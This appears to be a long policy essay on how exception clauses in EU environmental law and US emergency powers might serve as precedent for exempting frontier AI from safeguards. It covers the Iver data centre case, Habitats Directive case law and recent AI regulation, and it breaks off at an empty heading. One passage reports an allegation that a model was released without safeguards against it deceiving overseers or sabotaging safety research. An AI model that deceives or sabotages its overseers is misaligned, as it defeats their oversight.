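# Overriding-public-interest clauses and emergency powers as precedent for exempting frontier AI from safeguards

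## How laws set protections aside, and which AI safeguards exist

Many laws that protect people or nature contain exception clauses, which let an authority set the protection aside when it judges that something else matters more. Under such a clause, a minister may permit a building on land that planning rules protect, or an agency may excuse a factory from a pollution limit. European environmental law has an elaborate one, the test of "overriding public interest", and several US statutes give the president emergency powers with a similar effect. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now has its own safeguards against harm, which are legal duties, contract terms and voluntary company practices. Whether an exception clause could excuse AI developers from these safeguards, on the argument that a rival would otherwise win a race, depends on how existing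 clauses work and which safeguards exist.

In July 2025 the British government permitted a 90-megawatt data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire, on Green Belt land, where planning policy restricts building to keep cities from spreading. Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review* reports that the local council had refused the scheme twice before the government took over the decision. Angela Rayner, then the responsible minister, cited jobs, the need for data centres and a lack of alternative sites, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over "serious logical error" in data centre approval*. She did not require an environmental impact assessment, a formal study of the project's likely effects. Two campaign groups sued, and in January 2026 the government admitted its error and conceded the case. Global Action Plan's *Landmark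 data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) reports that the developer held out until April, when it agreed to make its environmental measures binding through a contract with the council.

The other case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for releases. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently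 over extended periods, which it believes the model lacks. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it has only proxies for such autonomy, not a definitive test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also describes a model that can take on long-running tasks, which doesn't settle the dispute but suggests that the distinction OpenAI drew was a fine one.

In Buckinghamshire, a minister openly used a legal power and gave reasons that opponents could challenge in court. In California, OpenAI interpreted its own rule, concluded that it did not apply, and went ahead without an official exemption. Planning law has long-established permits, assessments and judicial review, whereas the California statute was about a month old and holds a company to a plan that the company itself writes.

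### Five legal devices

A derogation is permission to depart from a rule that still applies to everyone else. An authority grants it if stated conditions are met. The law strictly protects bats, for example, so a developer whose work would affect them may need a derogation licence. Opponents of a 200-megawatt data centre in County Clare argued that the developer had to apply for this licence before it could get planning consent. The Irish High Court rejected the argument, BeBeez reported.

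A waiver is an official's decision that a named party need not meet a requirement. Rayner's approval at Iver without an impact assessment was close to a waiver. Strictly, a minister who decides that a project needs no assessment is applying the rule, not waiving it, but either way the developer does not have to provide one.

An exclusion leaves some cases outside a law's scope, so nobody has to grant an exception for them. The White House's testing framework for advanced AI works this way, though it isn't a statute. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models, so a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download falls outside it.

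In the United States, federal law preempts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, contains a three-year preemption clause aimed at state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judges it net-negative as written because it would preempt so much state law. The administration has also tried to displace state laws without a new statute, through a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes.

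An immunity clause leaves the duty in place but protects a party from liability for what it does in obeying an order. The Defense Production Act, which lets the US government put its own orders ahead of a company's other work, has such a clause. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a looser version, which covers voluntary sharing rather than obedience to an order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the act may shield companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats in the ways it allows.

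These devices differ widely in how much they leave for outsiders to see. Someone has to apply for a derogation or sign a waiver, so there is usually a document with a name on it. An exclusion produces no document after the law passes, and neither does preemption, which removes a protection for everyone at once without any developer asking for an exemption.

### Four questions to ask of an exception clause

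Whatever its form, an exception clause has to settle four things: what triggers it, who decides, what conditions apply, and who reviews the decision.

The trigger for setting protections aside at Iver was broad, since almost any data centre developer can claim that the country needs data centres, and one minister made the decision. The approval failed over its conditions. Rowan Smith, a solicitor for the challengers, said that nothing had secured the renewable energy safeguards on which the scheme relied. The approval was reviewed only because two groups had the money and patience to sue.

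For GPT-5.3-Codex, the disputed trigger was a combination of capabilities that OpenAI admits it cannot measure directly. OpenAI itself decided whether the model had that combination, on the advice of its own Safety Advisory Group, and no outside authority attached conditions to the release. California's Attorney General is responsible for review, but the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February.

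### The safeguards on frontier AI in December 2026

Among AI safeguards, the European Union's AI Act has the strongest enforcement. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" it poses. Most of these providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to comply, but the duties apply whether or not they sign. For the first year, the Commission could only talk to companies about their practices. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

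An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, which cover particular uses of AI, to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Staffing may limit enforcement against those models more than the delay does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the projected budget and headcount of the Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

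California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding too, though it requires less. Major AI companies must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must follow the framework and must not mislead anyone about whether they do. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the minimum requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A company may change its framework. Penalties can reach millions of dollars.

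Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will add detailed obligations for frontier developers and create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write rules. The AI Act and the RAISE Act both include exceptions in their own text.

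The oldest safeguards are developers' own policies. They include release frameworks, such as OpenAI's, and contractual limits on use, such as Anthropic's ban on the Pentagon using its model Claude for domestic mass surveillance. These policies began as promises, but SB 53 lets a state enforce the published frameworks, which is why a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's internal document became a legal question.

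The US federal government has no binding safeguard of this sort. It has Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump shelved it over worries about innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises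 a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

Before the order, the federal government already had agreements giving it access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not let the public see the testing. The Service expects the new arrangement to leave gaps too if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

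Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the agencies finished the framework in early August and that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to it. The White House did not publish it, and outsiders still did not know which models it covered when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October. Most of the four questions have no public answer for this framework. The trigger is a classified threshold. The NSA director makes the designation, but according to Axios, a mix of officials conducts the review, with no single office in charge. The conditions are unpublished. As for review, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court (section 5(c)). A company that wanted lighter treatment under such a scheme would hardly need an exception clause, since an official could agree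 to it.

### Has the federal framework become licensing?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models with advanced hacking abilities. It used its export-control powers, which govern the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models from the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a preview for a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

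The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers these steps together and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. It accepts that no single step amounts to a licence and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that the president now controls when models are released without explicit authority from Congress, and that a company that watches the government punish its competitor is not volunteering in any ordinary sense. People on the right have said much the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the GPT-5.6 episode showed Anthropic was not a special case.

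The main counterargument is that the order invokes no statute, so courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose permits on that basis, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues. The scheme therefore depends on companies cooperating, and the large ones have reason to, because partnership with the White House can protect their lead and keep smaller competitors out. As some evidence of this, a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that OpenAI had been working with the administration on its release since before the action against Anthropic. However, Altman told his staff that limited release was not the company's preferred long-term model, which suggests OpenAI was not getting what it wanted.

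Officials completed the framework in August, so neither the June directive nor the GPT-5.6 preview can have been an application of it. The government used export-control law to compel one company, but only made a request to OpenAI. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the voluntary framework itself became a licence. It better supports the narrower claim that in the summer of 2026 two leading US developers could not, in practice, keep their best models on general release without the administration's assent. The Brennan Center notes that developers could in theory release models over the government's objections, but know that they might face legal and financial retaliation. Whether they still need assent depends partly on a document that the public cannot read. Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary scheme that most of an industry joins tends to become the standard by which others judge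 the companies that stay out, even if it never becomes law.

### Three meanings of "precedent"

People use "precedent" in at least three senses when they argue about exception clauses. The strict sense is a court ruling that later courts must follow. For example, the British government abandoned its defence in the Iver case after the Supreme Court's findings in a different planning dispute, *CG Fry*.

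Precedent can also mean a legal model that drafters copy. New York was not obliged to follow California's statute, but it rewrote its RAISE Act to bring the two closer, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* indicates. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on the same idea, that developers should publish safety frameworks and carry them out. Exceptions can spread in the same way. Slaughter and May's *Power and Place* describes several European countries introducing fast-track consent routes for data centres.

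A precedent can also be a political example, which makes the next use easier because someone has already done it. Global Action Plan says that the outcome at Iver "establishes the precedent" that developers' environmental claims must be enforceable. This is legally wrong, because the case ended in concessions, and a contract between one developer and one council binds nobody else. But it may well be right as a prediction of how the next developer's lawyers will behave.

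Environmental and emergency law mostly provide copied or political precedent for frontier AI. A court that interprets a clause about protected habitats decides nothing about an AI statute. But if a legislature borrowed the clause's wording, judges would probably look to the older cases to interpret it. Political precedent doesn't need shared wording. For example, no published rule connected the directive to Anthropic with the request to OpenAI two weeks later.

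## The European test of overriding public interest

The most detailed European clause of this kind is Article 6(4) of the Habitats Directive, a nature conservation law that EU governments adopted in 1992. It applies to Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected sites for habitats, plants and animals. (The dispute at Iver did not turn on this test.)

Under Article 6(3), authorities must assess any project that could significantly affect a Natura 2000 site, and they may approve it only once they are sure that it will not damage the site's integrity. Article 6(4) allows a project to go ahead despite a negative assessment if there is no alternative solution, the project must proceed for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and the state compensates for the damage so that the network as a whole stays coherent. The reasons may be social or economic.

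The economic part of the test was a response to a 1991 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on Germany's dyke works at the Leybucht, a protected area for birds on the North Sea coast. The court accepted flood protection as a reason to shrink the area. It did not accept fishing boats' access to a harbour as a reason, and allowed those works only because they also created salt meadows and eased pressure on the site. Governments thought this too strict, according to Kütt (2015), in *Mõiste „Imperatiivsed ja erakordselt tähtsad avalikud huvid“ käsitlus Euroopa Komisjoni poolt*, a master's thesis on how the European Commission applies the test. They were negotiating the Habitats Directive at the time and wrote social and economic reasons into it, but kept the duty to compensate, as McGillivray (2012) points out in *Compensating Biodiversity Loss*.

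Article 6(4) also covers sites that states have classified under the Birds Directive. A site that a state should have classified but didn't stays under that directive's older, stricter rule, so a government gains nothing by failing to classify it. The Water Framework Directive has a looser test in Article 4(7), for projects, such as dams, that alter a river or change groundwater levels. A state can rely on overriding public interest or argue that the project's benefits to health, safety or sustainable development outweigh the benefits of healthy water. It can also reject an alternative because the cost is disproportionate. It must take all practicable steps to limit the harm, but it does not have to replace what is lost.

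### Measuring the damage, then looking for another way

The assessment comes first because every later step weighs something against the damage. The CJEU held in *Marie-Noëlle Solvay and Others v Région wallonne* (2012) that nobody can apply Article 6(4) without first knowing what the project would do to the site, and that a state must identify the damage precisely before choosing the right compensation. This is already difficult for an estuary, and the possible harms of an AI model would be much harder to identify in advance.

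Authorities can use the ordinary route only if, on the day they approve the project, no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be unharmed. Otherwise, they must refuse the project or turn to Article 6(4), which requires them to know what the damage will be. A developer who doesn't know what damage the project will do can therefore use neither route.

The CJEU's *Commission of the European Communities v Portuguese Republic* (2006) shows most clearly how much proof the "no alternative" condition requires. Portugal was building the A2 motorway from Lisbon to the Algarve, and one section crossed the western side of the Castro Verde bird area. The environmental study found 17 listed bird species there and described the road's overall impact as "significantly high". A government minister approved the route anyway in January 2000. The Commission argued that Portugal should have studied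 a corridor further west, across thinly populated plains outside the protected area.

Portugal mainly argued that the burden of proof lay with the Commission, which should define a better route if it believed one existed and show that it would work. Portugal added that the western corridor would harm several villages and a reservoir, and that the harm to the birds was marginal by comparison. Without deciding which route was better, the judges noted that Portugal had compared several routes that all crossed the bird area, and that the file contained no study of a corridor outside both the area and the villages. Such a corridor might have had difficulties, but nobody could rule it out at once, so Portugal had not shown that there was no alternative.

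On paper the test is very strict, because a state loses if it failed to examine an obvious alternative, even if examining it would have proved the state right. In practice, the section of motorway opened in July 2001 and had been in use for five years by the time of the judgment in October 2006. The judges declared Portugal in breach and ordered it to pay the costs of the case.

The judgment leaves open how much weight cost should carry. According to a 2010 account of Dutch law from Avosetta, a network of European environmental lawyers, authorities may consider cost but may not choose between alternatives on cost alone, and they need not consider an option that is plainly unaffordable from the start.

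### When a company's project can be a public interest

The Solvay case arose from a decree that the Walloon Parliament in Belgium passed in July 2008. The decree declared in advance that overriding reasons in the public interest existed for a list of works, mostly at the airports of Liège and Charleroi and on the railways. It also ratified permits that officials had already granted, including one that allowed a property company, Codic, to build a management and training centre at La Hulpe, near Brussels. Belgium's Council of State had already found the impact assessment for that centre incomplete, and the region's own nature authority had contradicted the assessment. Ratification turned the permits into legislation, so the Council of State could no longer review them. Opponents could only go to the Constitutional Court, where they could raise fewer objections.

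The CJEU refused to treat a parliament differently from any other authority. A legislature that approves a project must also make sure first that the site will not suffer. For permits under the separate directive on environmental impact assessment, the judges added that if no court has the power to check whether parliament really examined a project, any national court hearing the case must do so itself, and must set the ratifying law aside if necessary. (More recent legislation that presumes the public interest works differently, because the EU itself has written the presumption into law.)

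On the management centre, the judges said that an interest must be both "public" and "overriding", meaning important enough to weigh against the conservation of nature. Building or expanding a company's premises meets that standard only in exceptional circumstances. A private project could qualify if its nature and its economic and social context really gave it an overriding public interest, and if there were no alternative. A building to house a company's management did not qualify, even though the Belgian court's question mentioned that a large number of employees would work there.

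A privately owned project can pass the test, but jobs and investment are not enough, at least when almost any office development could bring the same benefits. The judgment gives no example of a private project that would pass.

### Electricity supply and the Doel reactors

Some interests pass the test much more easily. Belgium decided in 2003 to close its nuclear reactors after 40 years of operation, and Doel 1, near Antwerp, stopped producing in February 2015. That June, parliament passed a law giving it and neighbouring Doel 2 about ten more years, with some €700 million of modernisation works. It did so without the environmental assessments that EU directives require, although the reactors stand next to several protected sites. Two environmental associations sued.

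Belgium lost because it passed its law before carrying out the required assessments, according to the CJEU's summary of its ruling, *The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations* (2019). Belgium could have skipped the general environmental impact assessment only by showing that a risk to electricity supply was reasonably likely, that the project was too urgent to wait for an assessment, and that it had met the directive's remaining obligations, which it apparently had not. A government that claims urgency therefore needs evidence for that claim.

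The judges did, however, hold that keeping a country supplied with electricity at all times is an imperative reason of overriding public interest. The legal scholar Ilina Cenevska objects that this makes security of supply an overriding interest "by default", which outweighs habitats before anyone has looked at the particular site. She is right about that step of the test, but a state must still show that it has no alternative and must compensate for the damage. She also complains that neither the CJEU nor the Belgian Constitutional Court gave any guidance on how Belgium should compensate, and this is harder to answer.

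The CJEU also allowed the Belgian court to keep an unlawful measure in force for as long as strictly necessary, if ending it would create a genuine and serious threat of interruption to the electricity supply that the country could not avert by other means, such as imports. In March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the 2015 law but preserved its effects until the end of 2022 at the latest. It found that Belgium's neighbours could export only a limited amount of electricity, and it reached this decision even though Belgium had not yet recorded any disruption. Like Portugal, Belgium kept its project, at least for the time being, despite losing the case.

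### Priority sites and the Commission's opinion

The directive labels some habitats and species "priority". According to IEEP's *Habitats and species conservation* (2022), priority habitats are types in danger of disappearing, for which the EU has a special responsibility because so much of their natural range lies within it. The label can depend on a site's condition. In the CJEU's *European Commission v Ireland* (2026), a case over peat cutting, the Advocate General, who advises the judges, quoted the relevant list. It classes active raised bogs as a priority habitat, while degraded raised bogs that could still recover are protected but not priority.

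Where a priority habitat or species is present, a state acting by itself can rely only on human health, public safety, or benefits of primary importance for the environment. For any other reason, including an economic one, it must first obtain an opinion from the Commission.

In the Doel case, the judges held that the general aim of secure supply was not enough for such a site, and that only the need to avert a genuine and serious threat of interruption could count as public safety. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General, had drawn the line slightly differently. She treated a country's minimum supply as a matter of public safety, but thought its general wish for enough electricity to meet demand would need the Commission's opinion. Cenevska thinks the two approaches lead to the same result, but regrets that the judges did not say how a national court should recognise a serious threat. She contrasts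 the case with an earlier one in which Spain also cited security of supply, along with jobs, to defend open-cast coal mines near the habitat of brown bears, a priority species. The judges did not accept either as public safety.

The Commission's opinion isn't binding, so a government can go ahead despite a negative one, though the Commission may then take it to court. Environmental groups cannot challenge an opinion directly. Failing to request an opinion is riskier. McGillivray reports that in 2011 the Spanish Supreme Court annulled the approval of a motorway near Madrid solely because no one had requested an opinion. The Commission had dropped its own proceedings over the same road in favour of an assessment after the road was finished.

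### Fifteen opinions, one refusal

McGillivray examined all 15 opinions that the Commission had published by 31 July 2011, going back to the mid-1990s. Nine concerned Germany, and ten were for transport projects such as motorways, railways, airports and ports. The only negative opinion concerned an industrial and commercial development at Trupbach in Germany, which the Commission rejected in 2003 because there were alternatives. The Commission published two more opinions by the end of 2011, when his count ends.

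One refusal in 15 does not by itself prove the Commission was lenient. Governments may drop their weakest projects before asking, or ask only when they expect a favourable opinion. Opinions are also few compared with the number of projects that needed compensation. From 2007 to 2010, states notified the Commission of 21 such projects, and the Commission published three opinions. Kütt notes that Estonia had not used the exception as of 2013.

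The way the Commission reached its decisions makes leniency the likelier explanation. Its opinions run from four to ten pages and have to cover the damage, the alternatives, the public interest and the compensation. Officials told McGillivray that they looked at the "logic of the argumentation". The Commission worked from documents, apart from one site visit. It often asked governments for further information, but no opinion records it asking a project's opponents for any.

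The lawyer Ludwig Krämer, whose 2009 study McGillivray draws on, thought that none of the positive opinions would survive review by the CJEU on the reasoning they gave. No such review has ever happened, so his prediction depends on his reading of the case law. It is consistent with the Portuguese case, in which the judges looked closely at which routes the government had studied. Krämer also reported political interventions at the highest national level in six cases. McGillivray writes that economic reasons lay behind every positive opinion, and he doubts that the Commission examined the interest in nature as closely as the economic case.

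### Whether the compensation arrived

The test's most ambitious requirement is compensation. The directive requires states to take all the measures necessary to protect the Natura 2000 network. The European Commission's *Guidance document on Article 6(4) of the 'Habitats Directive' 92/43/EEC* (2007) does not treat cost as a reason to choose a weaker measure. The guidance is not binding, but authorities who ignore it take a legal risk. It states that the replacement habitat should normally be ready by the time the damage becomes irreversible, and suggests replacing well over one hectare for each hectare lost. It also acknowledges that a damaged habitat is very unlikely to return to its former state, so the extra hectares may not make up for what was lost.

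The Commission gave three of its positive opinions before the plans to compensate for the habitat damage were final. One was for the expansion of the Airbus factory in Hamburg, which involved filling in 171 hectares of protected tidal mudflats at the Mühlenberger Loch. The German authorities separated the decision to build from the decisions on compensation. By July 2007 the first aircraft were coming off the production line. In a 2008 evaluation, the research institute Ecologic found that the replacement habitat was nowhere near complete and that it was unclear whether it ever would be. At one replacement site the authorities had predicted room for 1,000 northern shovelers, a kind of duck, but observers counted closer to 50.

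The Commission opened proceedings against Germany over this in 2006 and closed them in 2007, apparently because of measures Germany had planned but not yet carried out. McGillivray found no other case in which the Commission pursued a state for failing to meet an opinion's conditions. Most opinions required monitoring reports, but states did not always submit them, and the Commission did not publish the ones it received.

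One bad case doesn't show that compensation generally fails. McGillivray says nobody can judge the overall results, because many projects were recent and new habitat takes decades to mature. He criticises the procedure because it would not detect a failure. There is some evidence that compensation is worse where the Commission gives no opinion. The Commission reviewed the cases that states only notified it of from 2004 to 2006, and found that the measures often had nothing to do with the damage, with some states offering visitor centres.

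### A data centre beside a bog

Suppose a company wants to build a large data centre on the edge of a raised bog in a Natura 2000 site, and draining the ground for the foundations would dry out ten hectares of peat. The bog is degraded but could recover, so it is a protected habitat but not a priority one.

The company's hydrologists have to work out how far the water table will fall and what that will do to the bog. If they report that the effect is uncertain but probably small, the authority cannot approve the project under the ordinary rule or yet use the exception in Article 6(4). Once they establish that ten hectares will dry out, the assessment is negative and the government can try the exception.

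The project probably fails at the search for alternatives. A motorway from Lisbon to the Algarve has to cross the land in between, but a data centre needs power, network connections and a plot to build on, and most countries have many places that offer all three. The company will want to describe its purpose narrowly, for instance as a data centre next to this particular substation by 2029, because a narrower purpose leaves fewer alternatives. The Portuguese case does not settle how narrow a purpose a government may accept. It does suggest that a government cannot dismiss another site as slower or more awkward without studying it, and that the government is responsible for the study.

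If there is no alternative site, the company must still satisfy Solvay. Its data centre is a private undertaking's premises, so it must show exceptional circumstances, and construction jobs and local investment will not be enough. A facility that ran the country's emergency services or hospital records would have a better case, provided that this was its actual function and those services were not just one possible customer among hundreds. The company could not easily rely on the reasoning in Doel, because a data centre uses electricity and does not supply it. It would have to persuade a court that computing capacity is now as basic a need as power, and none of these judgments establishes that.

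The state must then make up for the lost peat, for example by re-wetting thirty hectares of another damaged bog in the same region, ideally before the company starts digging. It must also tell the Commission what it has done. In practice the developer usually pays. This may be the easiest condition for a company spending billions on a building to meet formally, though a bog can take far longer to recover than a data centre takes to build.

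If the bog were still active, it would be a priority habitat, and the government would have to ask for the Commission's opinion unless it could justify the project on grounds of health, public safety or a major environmental benefit. Past opinions could support either approval or refusal. The Commission approved the Airbus expansion, which was also a private company's project, before the compensation was finished. The only project it refused, at Trupbach, was a commercial development that could have been built elsewhere, and the most obvious objection to a data centre on a bog is that it could be too.

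## When the law presumes the public interest: from wind farms to data centres

The company beside the bog would have to argue that its data centre serves a public interest important enough to justify losing the peat. For some kinds of project, EU law now settles part of that argument in advance. The EU first did this for wind and solar farms in 2022, and the European Commission has proposed a similar rule for a much wider group of projects, which it wants to include data centres.

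### From an emergency rule to a standing one

In December 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, EU governments adopted Council Regulation 2022/2577 to speed up permits for renewable energy. They used a treaty article meant for supply emergencies, which lets the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, legislate without the European Parliament. Article 3 told authorities to presume that renewable energy plants, their grid connections and storage are in the overriding public interest and serve public health and safety. The presumption applied when authorities weighed competing interests in individual cases under the Habitats, Birds and Water Framework Directives. Germany had put a similar rule into its renewable energy act that summer.

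The regulation was due to expire after 18 months, but ministers later extended parts of it to June 2025. By then, the revised Renewable Energy Directive of October 2023 already contained the presumption in Article 16f, which applies until the EU reaches climate neutrality. The EU's target date for that is 2050, so a presumption that ministers adopted for 18 months will probably last about a quarter of a century.

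The words "public health and safety" have two effects that "overriding public interest" alone would not. First, the Birds Directive has an exception for public health and safety but none for economic reasons, and a wind farm that will kill some protected birds may need that exception. Second, a government that relies on health or safety to approve a project that would damage a priority habitat does not need an opinion from the Commission. The judges in Doel set a strict test for public safety, but on the wording of Article 16f a wind farm is presumed to serve public health and safety whether or not the country is short of power.

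The Habitats Directive still requires authorities to measure the damage, look for alternatives and secure compensation. Member states may also exclude parts of their territory or certain technologies from the presumption, if they justify doing so. The preamble to the Renewable Energy Directive accepts that the presumption can be defeated by clear evidence of serious harm that cannot be mitigated or compensated for. In practice, an opponent now has to show why a particular wind farm does not matter enough, whereas before 2022 the developer had to show why it did.

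When ministers prolonged the emergency regulation, they also temporarily relaxed the requirement to rule out alternatives to a project. An authority could treat this requirement as met if no other option offered the same renewable capacity, through the same technology, in a similar time and without significantly higher costs. For renewables, this largely settled how narrowly a government may define a project's purpose, a question the Portuguese motorway case had left open.

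### "Presumed", "shall be considered", "may be considered"

In 2024 the EU applied the idea to factories and mines through the Critical Raw Materials Act and the Net-Zero Industry Act, which covers the manufacture of clean technologies such as batteries and solar panels. Both laws use weaker wording, and neither covers a whole industry automatically. A company must first have its project designated as strategic, by a national authority under the Net-Zero Industry Act or by the Commission under the Critical Raw Materials Act.

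| Law | Which projects benefit | Is the interest public? | Is it overriding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2022/2577 | All renewable plants, with their grid connections and storage | Presumed | Presumed |
| Renewable Energy Directive, Article 16f | The same, until climate neutrality | Presumed | Presumed |
| Net-Zero Industry Act | Factories that a national authority labels strategic | "Shall be considered" | "May be considered", if the project meets all the directives' conditions |
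| Critical Raw Materials Act | Mines, refineries and recycling plants that the Commission labels strategic | "Shall be considered" | "May be considered", on the same proviso |
| Proposal of December 2025 | Projects in sectors that EU law defines as strategic | "Shall be considered" | "May be considered", on the same proviso |

The last two columns are separate because the *Solvay* judgment required an interest to be both public and overriding. Under the two 2024 laws, the private owner of a lithium refinery with the strategic label doesn't have to prove that the refinery serves the public, which the property company Codic could not do for its management centre. The authority must accept that the refinery serves the public, but it can still decide that the habitat the refinery would destroy matters more.

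Only the renewables rules contain a full presumption of overriding public interest. Authorities could always find that a particular project had such an interest, so a law that merely permits the finding adds little legally, though it probably influences the people who decide. An official has more to explain when refusing a project the EU has called strategic than when refusing an ordinary factory, and a court reviewing an approval can weigh the statutory label in the developer's favour.

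### The proposal of December 2025

On 10 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a single regulation for environmental assessments in every sector. The *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (COM(2025) 984) covers assessments under five directives, including the Habitats, Birds and Water Framework Directives and the directive on environmental impact assessment.

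Much of the proposal would apply to all projects. An authority would have 60 days to decide whether a project needs a full assessment, a step known as screening, and 30 days to settle what the assessment must cover. Public consultation would last between 30 and 90 days. After confirming that it has all the information, the authority would have 90 days to reach a conclusion on the project's effects, and in exceptional cases it could extend a deadline by 30 days. The time a developer spends writing its environmental report would not count towards these deadlines. Member states could stop opponents from raising arguments in court that they could have raised during the permit procedure. If a project occasionally killed protected animals despite appropriate mitigation, the law would no longer class the killing as deliberate.

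Article 14 adds a "toolbox" of further advantages for strategic projects. The Commission's introduction names data centres among the strategic sectors, along with AI factories, which are publicly supported supercomputing centres for developing AI, and gigafactories, their much larger successors. The preamble also lists them among the projects that need faster permits. Article 14 itself doesn't list sectors. It gives the toolbox to those that existing EU law defines as strategic in order to speed up permits, and to any that future laws define this way, if those future laws refer to the regulation. The Commission could also add affordable housing by a separate decision. The preamble cites existing laws on raw materials, net-zero industry, semiconductors and the trans-European transport network, but none on data centres.

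The Commission therefore announced that it was including data centres, but under the binding text most of them would need another statute to qualify. It may have expected the Cloud and AI Development Act, then in preparation, to be that statute.

Projects must also "contribute to resilience and decarbonisation or resource efficiency". This wording is ambiguous. A project might need to improve resilience and also do one of the other two things, or resource efficiency alone might be enough. A data centre that reduces Europe's dependence on American cloud companies has a fair claim to resilience, but its claim to decarbonisation is harder to make, at least in Ireland, where campaigners cited by Euronews (2026) say that data centre demand is contributing to new fossil fuel power generation.

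### What the three tools would do

The toolbox is in the proposal's annex, the European Commission's *Toolbox for strategic sectors or categories* (2025). Its first tool is the public-interest rule in the last row of the table. The authority must give "specific consideration" to the project's strategic nature, and member states may exclude certain areas or technologies where justified. As in the 2024 laws, the rule applies "provided that all the conditions set out in those Directives are fulfilled".

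The proviso severely limits the tool. If the data centre beside the degraded bog had the strategic label, the government would still need the hydrologists' findings, a study of other plots and another bog to re-wet. The label would help the company where *Solvay* had hurt it, because the authority would have to accept that the data centre serves a public interest and could more easily find that interest overriding. But the most likely reason for the project to fail was that a data centre can be built elsewhere, which the label would not change.

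The annex might help more if the bog were active, and so a priority habitat. It lets an authority treat a strategic project as serving public health and safety, and a government might use this to approve the data centre without the Commission's opinion. The proviso counts against that reading, because the directives' conditions include a real reason of health or safety, which the judges in Doel read narrowly. A court would have to decide whether the permission or the proviso prevailed.

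The second tool is tacit approval, which treats a request as approved if the authority has not responded by the deadline. The annex allows it only for intermediate steps, never for the final permit, and only in countries whose law already has the principle. It also excludes any project subject to an assessment under the directives, and therefore most projects that would seriously harm nature.

Data centres are an awkward case because EU law doesn't automatically require an environmental impact assessment for them. National authorities decide through screening whether one is needed. Once an authority has decided that a data centre needs no assessment, the project could pass the remaining intermediate steps by default if authorities don't respond. The annex doesn't make clear whether screening is one of those steps. If it is, an overworked authority could exempt a data centre from assessment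 simply by failing to respond. A court would probably reject this, since the existing directive requires authorities to publish their reasons when they decide that no assessment is necessary. The British government's concession over Iver shows how much can depend on a screening decision.

The third tool would require courts to handle disputes about strategic projects by the fastest procedure that national law already offers, while respecting the usual rights of defence of individuals and local communities. It would have no effect in countries without a fast procedure.

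### Delay, dependence and staff

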